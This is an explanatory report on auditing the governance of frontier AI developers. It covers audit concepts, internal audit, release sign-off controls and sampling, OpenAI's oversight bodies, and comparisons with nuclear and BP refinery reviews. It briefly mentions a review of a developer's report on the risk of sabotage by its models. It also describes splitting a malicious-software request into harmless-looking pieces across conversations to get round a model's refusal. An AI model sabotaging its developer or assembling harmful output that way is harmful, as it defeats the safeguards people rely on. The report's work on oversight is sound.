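# Governance Audits of Frontier AI: Assessing the Companies, Institutions, Standards and Norms

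## What a governance audit is

A governance audit is an independent examination of how an organisation, or a set of institutions, makes decisions, controls risk and assigns responsibility. In AI, the term applies mainly to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model tester might check whether a new model can help write malicious software, while a governance auditor asks who at the company saw the results, whether that person could have delayed the release, and what the company did if the results were bad.

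Governance audits take their vocabulary from older fields. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic and independent process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. Suppose that a developer has promised, in a published policy, that its board will see the results of certain safety tests before every release. The developer is the auditee. The auditor is the person or team examining it, and the audit client is whoever asked for the examination, perhaps a regulator, a customer or the developer itself. The promise is the criterion, though a law, a contract or an industry standard could also be one. Evidence is records, statements and other information that the auditor can check, in this case the board minutes,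 the dates on the test reports and an interview with a director. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to reach a finding, for example that the board had the results in time for two releases and a week late for a third. The auditor then weighs all the findings against the purpose of the audit to reach a conclusion.

An audit also needs people who rely on it, and writers on AI audits differ over who they should be. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) chiefly have the developer's own managers and directors in mind. The auditor gives them a full report on the company's weaknesses, usually unpublished, and passes selected evidence to law enforcers and to firms that build products on the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need a reliable way to check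 developers' promises, so they should receive a summary or redacted version while the board receives the full report. A confidential report can help a willing company fix its weaknesses, but it is no use to an insurer who never sees it. The justified confidence that an audit gives to those who rely on it is usually called assurance, and it comes in different levels.

An audit, then, is a systematic, independent examination of evidence against stated criteria or questions, ending in a reported conclusion. Including questions broadens ISO's definition, which assumes there are requirements to check against. This is hard to avoid when auditing AI developers, because much of what an outsider would want to know about them isn't covered by any written rule.

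### Audits and their neighbours

People often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably in AI. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation very broadly as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them, and they reserve verification for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit may include both. But a score on a hacking test alone doesn't show whether the company handled a dangerous capability properly. To determine that, someone independent must compare the score with a criterion and report a conclusion.

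Audits are harder to distinguish from inspections. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and related work, defines both as ways of determining whether something meets requirements, and either can apply to a product or a process. In practice, inspectors and auditors look at different things. In a building, for example, an inspector looks at the fire doors, while an auditor looks at how the owner makes sure that somebody checks them, and may open a few to see whether the arrangement works.

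In certification, which often follows an audit, a certifier decides that the organisation meets the requirements and issues a certificate. A good audit can find many faults and lead to no certificate. A rating places several companies on a common scale so that outsiders can compare them, but even the highest-rated company may be careless. Raters may work entirely from public documents.

An accident investigation begins with a harmful event and works backwards to its causes. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, as Brundage and colleagues recount, the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed both flaws in the reactor's design and a wide range of human errors and breaches of operating rules. A governance auditor would look for such errors and breaches while the reactor was still running.

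### Four distinctions

Internal auditors belong to a unit inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. External auditors come from outside the company. A check on whether engineers followed the release procedure is internal if the developer's own audit unit makes it and external if an independent firm does. But an outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control still performs what ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls a "first-party" activity, which is in effect internal. A customer who audits a supplier is a second party. A third party is independent and has no interest in the result as a user. ISO counts regulators as third parties, while ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect consumers as second parties.

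Mökander and colleagues argue that internal auditors have better access to the company's affairs but may collude with the people they check, and that managers can ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors, they say, are more credible but see less of the company. They conclude that developers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) need external audits, mainly because fast-growing capabilities and strong competition worsen the conflict of interest inside the company. External auditors must still work with the developer to get the access they need, which raises doubt about how independent they will remain.

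Compliance audits check conduct against fixed rules, whereas risk audits are open-ended inquiries into how an organisation finds and controls risk. A compliance auditor might check whether the board received the promised test results for each of a developer's last three releases. A risk auditor might ask how the company would notice a danger that its policy does not name. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues argued that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance, partly because standards and regulations for language models had yet to emerge. That reason is weaker now that auditors have more rules to work from. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues could compare company policies with a European code of practice and with legislation in California and New York. However, a company can still satisfy all of these rules while overlooking a hazard they do not cover.

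A single audit describes an organisation at one date, while continuous auditing follows it as it changes. If an auditor approves the controls on access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model) in March, and the company moves the weights to another data centre in April, the approval describes a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They consider periodic deep reviews sufficient for governance and safety culture, which change slowly, provided there are extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release. Automated monitoring can follow the parts that change from day to day.

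A governance audit examines the organisation that makes an AI system, while a technology audit examines the system itself. Suppose a model sometimes helps users plan a cyberattack. A technology auditor would query the model repeatedly to learn how often this happens. A governance auditor would look at who was responsible for finding the fault, what the company rewarded, and why it went ahead with the release.

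### Governance, model and application audits

The term "governance audit" entered the AI field largely through a 2023 paper by Mökander and colleagues, who took it from IT auditing and safety engineering, where the practice already had a long history. They divided technology audits into two layers, with governance audits as the third.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | When | A fault the auditor might find |
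|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Before other firms adapt the model | Nobody has clear authority to stop a release |
| Model audit | The capabilities and limits of the trained model | After initial training, before deployment in particular products | The model reveals personal data from its training material |
| Application audit | A product built on the model, and its effects over time | Continuously during use | A recruitment tool treats some applicants unfairly |

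The authors argue that the layers work only in combination. A developer that intends to monitor how its model behaves in use needs a plan for doing so, and a governance auditor has to confirm that the plan exists. Findings from monitoring particular products then go back to the developer, which can change its procedures. Some matters belong to more than one layer. Collecting training data is a company procedure, but biases in the data show up in the model, so governance and model auditors may both need to examine it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) applies the same division to systems that produce images, audio and code.

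Of the six areas of risk they consider, Mökander and colleagues expect governance audits to act directly on only two, malicious use and leaks of sensitive information. They expect an indirect effect on most of the others, including discrimination and misinformation. This modest estimate should not be applied directly to frontier developers, because the list of risks, taken from a 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues on harms from language models, leaves out some that matter a great deal at the frontier. The risks of model theft and of harm from a powerful system that a company uses only internally depend much more on how the company runs itself, and tests of public products may never reveal them.

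Brundage and colleagues build on that point by arguing that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. An auditor who examines only one of these and draws conclusions about the whole commits what they call an abstraction error. Their "frontier AI audit" therefore covers both technology and organisation. The organisational part is a company governance audit, meaning a governance audit of a single developer.

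### The organisations involved

The set of frontier developers changes over time. Brundage and colleagues place a system at the frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a framework is a natural first criterion for an auditor, but a weak one on its own, because a company that promises little can easily keep its word.

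Governments have set up institutes to test models, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, their pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Standards bodies such as ISO write requirements and guidance that organisations can adopt voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has issued some initial best practices.

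Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety work. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access available to the public, and they depended on developers' goodwill for anything more and sometimes for money. A few had gone further. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed grades of confidence. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so they have an interest in this judgment. It is still a modest judgment, since the paper also states that frontier AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist.

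### One company or the whole landscape

All these bodies, together with the laws and norms that affect developers, make up the governance landscape. Unlike auditing a company, auditing the landscape would require checking whether each institution can do its job and whether someone is responsible for every serious risk.

It is unclear whether a landscape can be an auditee. ISO uses the word for an organisation or part of one, and a landscape has no board to receive the report and no management to give access to files. Mökander and colleagues define the subject of an audit more broadly, as a system, an organisation, a process or any combination of these. A landscape audit is possible under that definition, but it will consist largely of open questions about risk, because no single rulebook covers all the institutions concerned.

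Brundage and colleagues mention a risk that shows why governance audits are needed, but they leave it outside the design of their own audits. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, a power cut does more damage. Imagine that hospitals, banks and water companies have all handed routine work to services from three developers. Auditors visit the three and rightly pass them all, because each has followed its safety framework, protected its models and told customers honestly how often the service may fail. Then a regional power failure stops several data centres on the same afternoon, and the hospitals, banks and water companies discover that few of their staff remember how to do the work by hand. No developer broke a promise, and none could have seen the danger in its own records, which listed only its own customers. The energy regulator monitored the grid and the testing institute monitored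 the models, but no one was responsible for measuring how much the country as a whole depended on AI.

Brundage and colleagues have a sensible reason for the omission. They want company audits to deal with harms that can be traced directly to what a company did or failed to do, and they say they do not oppose audits of wider risks. But if every company audit covers only those directly traceable harms, someone else needs to examine the wider risks.

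Existing rules already have a smaller gap of this kind. In a January 2026 comparison, Brundage and colleagues found that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, did not cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, while company policies and the European code partly covered them. An auditor using only those two laws would have no criterion for failing a company over such harms. Other legislation may fill the gap, and a landscape auditor would have to check.

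Brundage and colleagues reviewed third-party assessment of frontier AI on seven dimensions, including access, rigour and independence. They found that assessors concentrated on what models can do and paid comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture. The review falls short of an audit of the whole landscape because it covers only evaluators, and because some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do the kind of work under review. A full audit would also have to cover regulators, testing institutes and standards bodies, and the people conducting it would need to be independent of all these institutions, including the evaluators.

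## What an auditor examines inside an AI developer

An audit of one company's governance has a clearer subject than an audit of AI governance as a whole, but a large developer produces more records than any auditor could read, so the auditor has to choose what to examine.

Mökander and colleagues describe three tasks as a minimum baseline for governance auditors. One is to review the company's governance structures, to check whether development follows good practice and whether quality controls would catch risks specific to language models. Mökander and colleagues think confirmation bias may keep the company's own quality experts from seeing critical flaws. They also advise auditors to keep accountability separate from blame at this stage, because the review works best when staff help find problems.

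Another task is to create an audit trail, a dated record of how a developer built a model. It covers the model's intended use, the design choices the developer made and why, the data it used and how it tested the result. Much of this can go into system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The trail lets someone check later whether the model met legal requirements, and developers who have to write down their reasons may think harder about them. However, an auditor who creates the trail will later have to check their own work. It seems safer for the developer to keep the records during development, and for the auditor to test whether they are complete and whether anyone wrote them afterwards.

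The remaining task is to map roles and responsibilities, so that when something fails it is clear who should have prevented it. Mökander and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Researchers found that these systems were less accurate for women with darker skin, and the suppliers quickly improved the systems once the findings were public. Mökander and colleagues conclude that poor risk management was at fault. Perhaps nobody had been responsible for checking whether accuracy differed between groups.

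For all three tasks, the auditor needs access to premises, documents and staff under a nondisclosure agreement. Mökander and colleagues want this access to include high-risk projects that the company would rather not discuss publicly.

### Questions for a frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues add questions that matter more at the frontier. Their auditor would examine how a company decides to develop and release models, how it responds to incidents, how clearly it assigns responsibility, and its safety culture, the shared habits that shape how staff treat safety when it conflicts with other aims. The auditor would also examine how the company uses its own models. A developer may run a powerful model internally long before releasing it, and a company with strict rules for releases may have few or no rules for internal use.

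An auditor can ask who could have refused the last release, and whether that person has ever refused one. The auditor can also ask who decides whether a model may change the company's own code, how long news of the last serious incident took to reach someone who could shut the system down, and what happened to the last employee who held up a launch. To test whether responsibilities are clear, the auditor can ask two managers separately who is in charge of a particular risk and compare their answers.

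The answers also help the auditor judge other evidence. Suppose a safety report describes a new model's test results as reassuring. If the person who wrote it earns a bonus when the model ships on time, the auditor will want to see the raw results.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about a company from a sound finding about one part of it.

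Portfolio blindness is the mistake of judging a developer by its most visible or best-behaved system. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research versions, partner previews and internal tools. An auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss that the company's engineers are using a more capable version with far wider permissions.

Configuration drift occurs when a model stays the same but the tools, filters or settings around it change. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in May, when it can only answer questions. In June the company lets it browse the web and send email, and relaxes a filter that had annoyed customers. The model's weights are identical, but the May finding no longer describes the product. A finding can also be inaccurate from the start if the auditor tests a trial copy whose settings differ from those customers get.

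Components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a model may refuse to write malicious software when asked outright, but a user can request harmless-looking components in separate conversations and assemble them. Judging a system by its parts can also make a company look worse than it is, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

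The last kind, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that reassured the auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and there are probably other cases that aren't public.

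Governance auditors can make a similar mistake if they look only at governance. As Gomez, Buick and colleagues point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the credit-reference company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents before hackers breached it in 2017. Investigators found that the hackers had used known weaknesses that the company had failed to patch. An auditor who had read only the policies might well have passed the company.

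Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, though they admit this is hard. A narrower audit is still useful if the auditor makes clear what it left out.

### Three lines of defence

Many large companies, especially in finance, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies this model to AI companies. The first line is the managers who develop and run the products, from the research lead on a single project up to the chief technology officer. They are responsible for the risks their products create. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise these managers but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

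Suppose a research lead tests a model for dangerous capabilities and proposes a release date. A compliance officer compares the results with the company's safety framework and objects that one test is missing. Months later, an internal auditor checks whether anyone ran the missing test and reports the answer to the directors. Schuett argues that directors need this help because outside directors work only part-time and otherwise depend on executives for information.

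The model is also meant to expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling, but its critics think it may create them. Schuett quotes their complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Compliance staff may also lack the expertise to argue with a senior researcher, and may not realise that they see only what operating managers choose to show them.

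There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines together reduce risk. The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better and includes studies that link it to stronger controls and fraud prevention. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the actual risk, and Schuett accepts that results from other industries may not apply to AI.

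An AI developer's safety team also does not fit neatly into one line. Researchers who build safeguards into a model are doing first-line work. If they also decide whether those safeguards are good enough for release, they are checking themselves. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. Someone in that position may be well placed to make researchers take safety seriously, but may also have to decide whether a model from their own department is too dangerous to release. An auditor would ask who else can object, and whether they can reach the board without going through that executive.

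### Setting up internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could identify safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He also notes that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an audit's effectiveness depends on whether individual auditors are good enough to notice what is wrong. Brundage and colleagues add that internal audit on its own is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Its main value is therefore to the board.

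Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit unit.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to cover | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost more and date faster. Governance audits are cheap but can lose touch with technical reality |
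| Who does the work | The company's own staff; staff together with outside specialists; an outside firm | Staff know the company and keep sensitive material inside it. Outsiders may look more independent |
| How often | Yearly; two to four times a year; one-off reviews lasting six to eight weeks; continuous automated checks | Frequent audits stay current but take time from the teams under audit |
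| What auditors may see | Charters and organisation charts; written procedures; interviews and incident records; technical material such as logs and model weights | Wider access supports firmer findings but increases the risk of leaks |

Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists when necessary, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. A company can also change this arrangement later. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024, and a developer with no auditors could start the same way. Gomez and colleagues base their recommendations on professional standards and practice in other industries, and have not tested them at a frontier developer.

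### How quickly governance findings go out of date

According to Gomez and colleagues, governance findings stay valid longer than findings about models. People keep inventing new ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a company rarely changes who has authority over its decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend deep reviews of governance once or twice a year.

Gomez and colleagues also cite a counterexample, Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth on that scale can create new teams and reporting lines long before the next annual audit.

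OpenAI's summer of 2026 is a harder test of an auditor's map of responsibilities. The head of safety reportedly left, and the company disputed a report about its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI said the team remained. If the reports were right about the head of safety, a map finished in June had the wrong person in charge of safety by mid-August. Outsiders also could not tell whether the preparedness team still belonged on it. An auditor with access could probably have settled the matter in a day or two by comparing organisation charts and asking the team's members whom they reported to and what they had worked on since July.

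One company's turbulent summer does not refute the claim that governance findings last longer than findings about models. A finding that a model resists misuse may become outdated within days, when someone publishes a new trick, and few companies reorganise that often. But the summer's changes weaken the case for leaving governance unexamined for a year. They also suggest that auditors should separate formal powers from the people who exercise them. A committee may keep its right to stop a release for years, even if the staff who prepare its papers change in a week. A new safety framework would have a larger effect than a change of staff, because it changes the criteria themselves. A yearly review would make more sense if the auditor also returned whenever the company changed a post, team or policy on which a finding depended. The one-off reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe would suit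 these return visits.

### What developers disclose about board oversight

The powers and work of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are partly public. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1, in 2024 and were to receive regular reports on later models.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted about a year ago, a committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, according to the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had used its authority to delay releases. His testimony is better evidence than a charter because it describes what the committee did, but he was speaking about a committee he leads. Not For Private Gain calls the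 evidence limited. An auditor would ask for the minutes to learn which releases the committee delayed, for how long, and what the company fixed in the meantime.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human interests. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, expects him to strengthen the committee's work. Taylor's two posts would also interest an auditor, because the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

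Internal audit is harder to see from outside the company. A safety committee cannot replace it, because internal auditors would report to that committee, among other bodies. OpenAI's 2024 statement describes technical reports to its safety committee and regular contact between the committee and the company's safety and security teams. Unless someone independent of management checks what those teams send, the directors can rely only on management's account.

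In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance as well as technical matters. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report did so in part, but METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must now decide who will assess their risk management and report to the board. The code allows either internal auditors or an outside firm.

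### One control, from rule to practice

A control is a step a company takes to limit a risk. For example, a developer might require its head of safety to sign a statement before each release confirming that staff have completed the required tests and that the results are acceptable. An auditor would examine this control in three stages.

| Stage | Question | Records | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
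| Written rule | Is there a rule, and which releases does it cover? | Safety framework, release policy, committee charter | Head of safety, company secretary |
| Design | If everyone followed the rule, would it stop an unsafe release? | Release checklist, organisation chart, software permissions, bonus scheme | Release manager, compliance staff |
| Operating effectiveness | Did the control work each time? | Signed statements, test reports, deployment logs, escalation logs, board minutes | Engineers who ran the tests, staff who objected, directors |

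The rule's wording may leave a loophole. If it applies only to "major" releases, the auditor needs to know who decides what counts as major, because a manager in a hurry could avoid the rule by calling a new model an update.

A clear rule may still be badly designed. For example, the head of safety may receive the test results on the morning of a launch that the company has already announced, and may report to the executive who announced it. Or the release software may work without the required signature, so the control depends on someone remembering to get it. An auditor can find faults like these without examining past releases.

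To test operating effectiveness, the auditor needs evidence of what people did. The auditor compares the time on each signature with the time the model went live, according to the deployment log. A signature dated two days after launch is a failure, even if the form is otherwise complete. The auditor also compares digital fingerprints of the model files to check that customers received the model that passed the tests.

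Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite a recorded and unresolved objection. Records that show only prompt approvals could mean that the developer prepares its releases very carefully, or that the head of safety approves every release without scrutiny. The records may look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to talk to the people involved.

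Restrictions on interviews are serious. In November 2026, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee not on an approved list contacted the assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

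These limits may be tolerable for the work OpenAI has in mind, checking particular safety claims, but they would severely hamper an auditor testing the sign-off. The most useful witness would be an engineer who knew that a manager had skipped it, and that engineer may well keep quiet if the company must be told about the conversation beforehand.

### How many releases to check

Auditors often examine a sample of records because they lack the time to examine them all. Suppose a developer made 12 releases last year and skipped the sign-off for 2 of them. An auditor picks 4 releases at random and leaves 8 unchecked. The chance that one of the faulty releases is among those 8 is 8/12. If it is, 7 of the other 11 releases are unchecked, so the chance that the other faulty release is also unchecked is 7/11. The chance that the auditor misses both and finds four correct signatures is therefore 8/12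 × 7/11, or about 42%.

If the auditor checks 8 of the 12 releases, the chance of missing both skipped sign-offs is 4/12 × 3/11, or about 9%. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to check 9. If the developer had skipped the sign-off only once, an auditor who checked 9 releases would still miss it a quarter of the time.

Sampling works far better when there are many records. If a company skipped approval for 200 of 1,200 routine software changes, the failure rate would be the same as in the example of the releases. But an auditor who checked just 17 changes at random, under 2% of the total, would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 200 failures. For the releases, the auditor had to check three-quarters of the records. It may also be enough to know roughly how often the control fails for software changes, whereas a single unsafe release could do great harm. When a developer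 makes only a dozen releases a year, the auditor should check every one.

All of these figures assume that the auditor chooses the sample at random. If the company chooses it, the calculation means nothing.

Checking every release also requires a complete list of releases. A manager who skipped the sign-off may also have left the release off the company's list, so the auditor should compile a separate list from deployment logs, customer contracts and public announcements. That list could still omit a model that only the company's own engineers used. To find it, the auditor would need records of what the company's computers ran.

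## How other high-risk industries review company governance

Outsiders have rarely examined an AI developer's governance in such depth, so most practical experience of this work comes from other industries. American nuclear operators began reviewing one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and still do. BP, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Boeing each underwent one large review after a disaster or a scandal. All these reviewers had to find out whether staff followed the company's written policies, but they had very different means of making the company change.

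### Nuclear operators reviewing one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and the operators misread what was happening. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, says that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had until then concentrated on how plants operated and left their management to the owners. Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to fill this gap, though no law required them to.

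The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers and managers on loan from other power companies, who watch operators at work, question staff and read records. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grade from the public but shares it with the heads of the other power companies at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant got a poor grade must then face peers who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

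In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in how American nuclear plants were run after Three Mile Island, and considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to the operators' shared fate, which is partly financial. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator must contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance will pay. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the operators insure one another, and that a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

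Devanney is scornful of the NRC and gives INPO most of the credit, but the case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the managers' recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's most senior executives soon left. Pressure from other operators worked much better once the plant was closed and losing money.

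It is also hard to say how much of the wider improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC introduced new equipment requirements and began to treat human performance as part of plant safety, so plants were responding to both bodies. INPO and the NRC now work closely together, and jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of American nuclear safety for other governments to review.

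After the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to arrange similar reviews across borders. WANO also keeps its reports confidential. That probably makes plant staff more willing to admit faults to reviewers, but people living near a plant have to trust the result without seeing the report.

### The Baker Panel and BP's refineries

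On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery had two more serious accidents that summer. In August the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel to review its safety culture and its oversight of its American refineries. The CSB told BP to fund the panel and give it full access to records and employees.

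BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the panel that October, according to the trade publication Reliable Plant. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, led it. The other ten members included a union safety official, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a professor of system safety and retired executives from DuPont and ConocoPhillips. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, covered all five of BP's US refineries. Its charter barred it from assigning blame for past events and left investigating the causes of the explosion to the CSB.

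The panel could not compel anyone to testify, so it depended on cooperation. Its members and staff interviewed more than 700 people, including 360 hourly workers and 349 refinery managers, supervisors and professionals. No lawyer or representative of BP or the union sat in on the workers' interviews. The panel's staff made no transcript and promised not to tell BP what anyone had said. BP's lawyers did attend the interviews with senior managers.

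BP handed over most of what the panel asked for, and the panel and its staff read more than 340,000 pages. BP withheld personnel files, legally privileged documents, some emails and a few papers it called sensitive, though it described some of these in briefings. The panel did not doubt BP's good faith, but it had no way to challenge a claim of legal privilege.

Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City the panel relied mainly on an audit that BP already had to commission under a settlement with the workplace-safety regulator, and it sent its own consultants to observe. The consultants checked samples of equipment and records to see whether staff followed the safety procedures or whether these were "paper systems". At the Whiting refinery in Indiana they examined eight rupture disks, which are thin metal plates that burst when pressure gets too high,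 so that the pressure can escape through a relief valve. Pressure trapped behind a disk can stop it from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded abnormal pressure at seven of the eight disks in their quarterly logs for two years. The consultants told the refinery's managers immediately, and BP corrected the fault without waiting for the panel's report.

BP had thought its refineries were becoming safer because its injury rates were falling. But injury rates mostly measure personal safety, which concerns falls, strains, car crashes and other accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. The explosion was a failure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. This requires different precautions, since a harness that protects a worker from a fall is no help if the pipe overhead has corroded. Personal injuries are also common enough to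 count and compare every year, whereas a refinery can go years without an explosion while its alarms fail and its inspections fall behind.

BP had good reason to work on personal safety, since driving accounted for 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors in 2003. However, it also tied its managers' pay to injury figures. Before 2006, the only safety measure in the performance contract of the executive in charge of refining was the rate of injuries that kept people off work. The Texas City manager's contract for 2005 set targets for injuries, vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gases. Only the spill target was even arguably related to process safety. A bonus for low injury figures may also discourage people from reporting injuries.

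BP's senior managers also had trouble learning about problems at its refineries. BP combined the refineries' figures as it passed them upwards, so the figures that formally reached the refining and marketing division didn't show how any individual refinery was doing. BP's safety auditors mainly checked whether the systems required by law existed, and repeatedly found some of the same faults. The Texas City refinery had had nine managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

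BP published the panel's report in January 2007 and said it would carry out the recommendations. One was that the board should hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on progress. In March 2007, the CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP for the explosion in a statement on its own investigation. It called for BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The Department of Energy (2007) sent the panel's findings to its own facilities as a warning.

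The panel suspected that other companies had similar problems, but it could not say whether BP was worse than its competitors because it had no comparable interviews, surveys or technical reviews from any other company.

### Measuring safety culture

Safety culture shows in how staff treat safety when it conflicts with output, cost or a deadline, but definitions of it differ. The Baker Panel collected definitions including one from 1993, by a British advisory committee on nuclear safety, that covers people's competence and behaviour as well as their values. A questionnaire can show what people believe, but reviewers need other evidence of their behaviour.

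The panel could find no suitable questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote one with 65 statements. Workers could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree or say they had no opinion. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at the five refineries (72%) took part anonymously. The panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

One statement was that refinery management gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans". The table shows the percentage of each group that disagreed or tended to disagree.

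| Group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 17 | 12 | 29 | 54 | 16 |
| Maintenance technicians | 19 | 5 | 31 | 44 | 18 |
| Operations managers | 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

At every BP refinery surveyed, managers were more satisfied than the operators who ran the equipment. Toledo, in Ohio, had the widest gap and the worst results, even though the explosion had happened at the Texas City refinery. BP had been trying to improve Texas City for a year by the time of the survey, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a reviewer who visited only Texas City would have missed the refinery whose workers trusted management least.

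The interviews at Toledo supported the same conclusion. Senior managers there typically said that production and savings did not override process safety, but many lower and middle managers doubted it, and hourly workers widely believed that production came first. BP also had a June 2004 report from a consulting firm, which concluded that Toledo's culture put getting the job done ahead of safety. Agreement among workers, lower and middle managers, and an earlier outside report is much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

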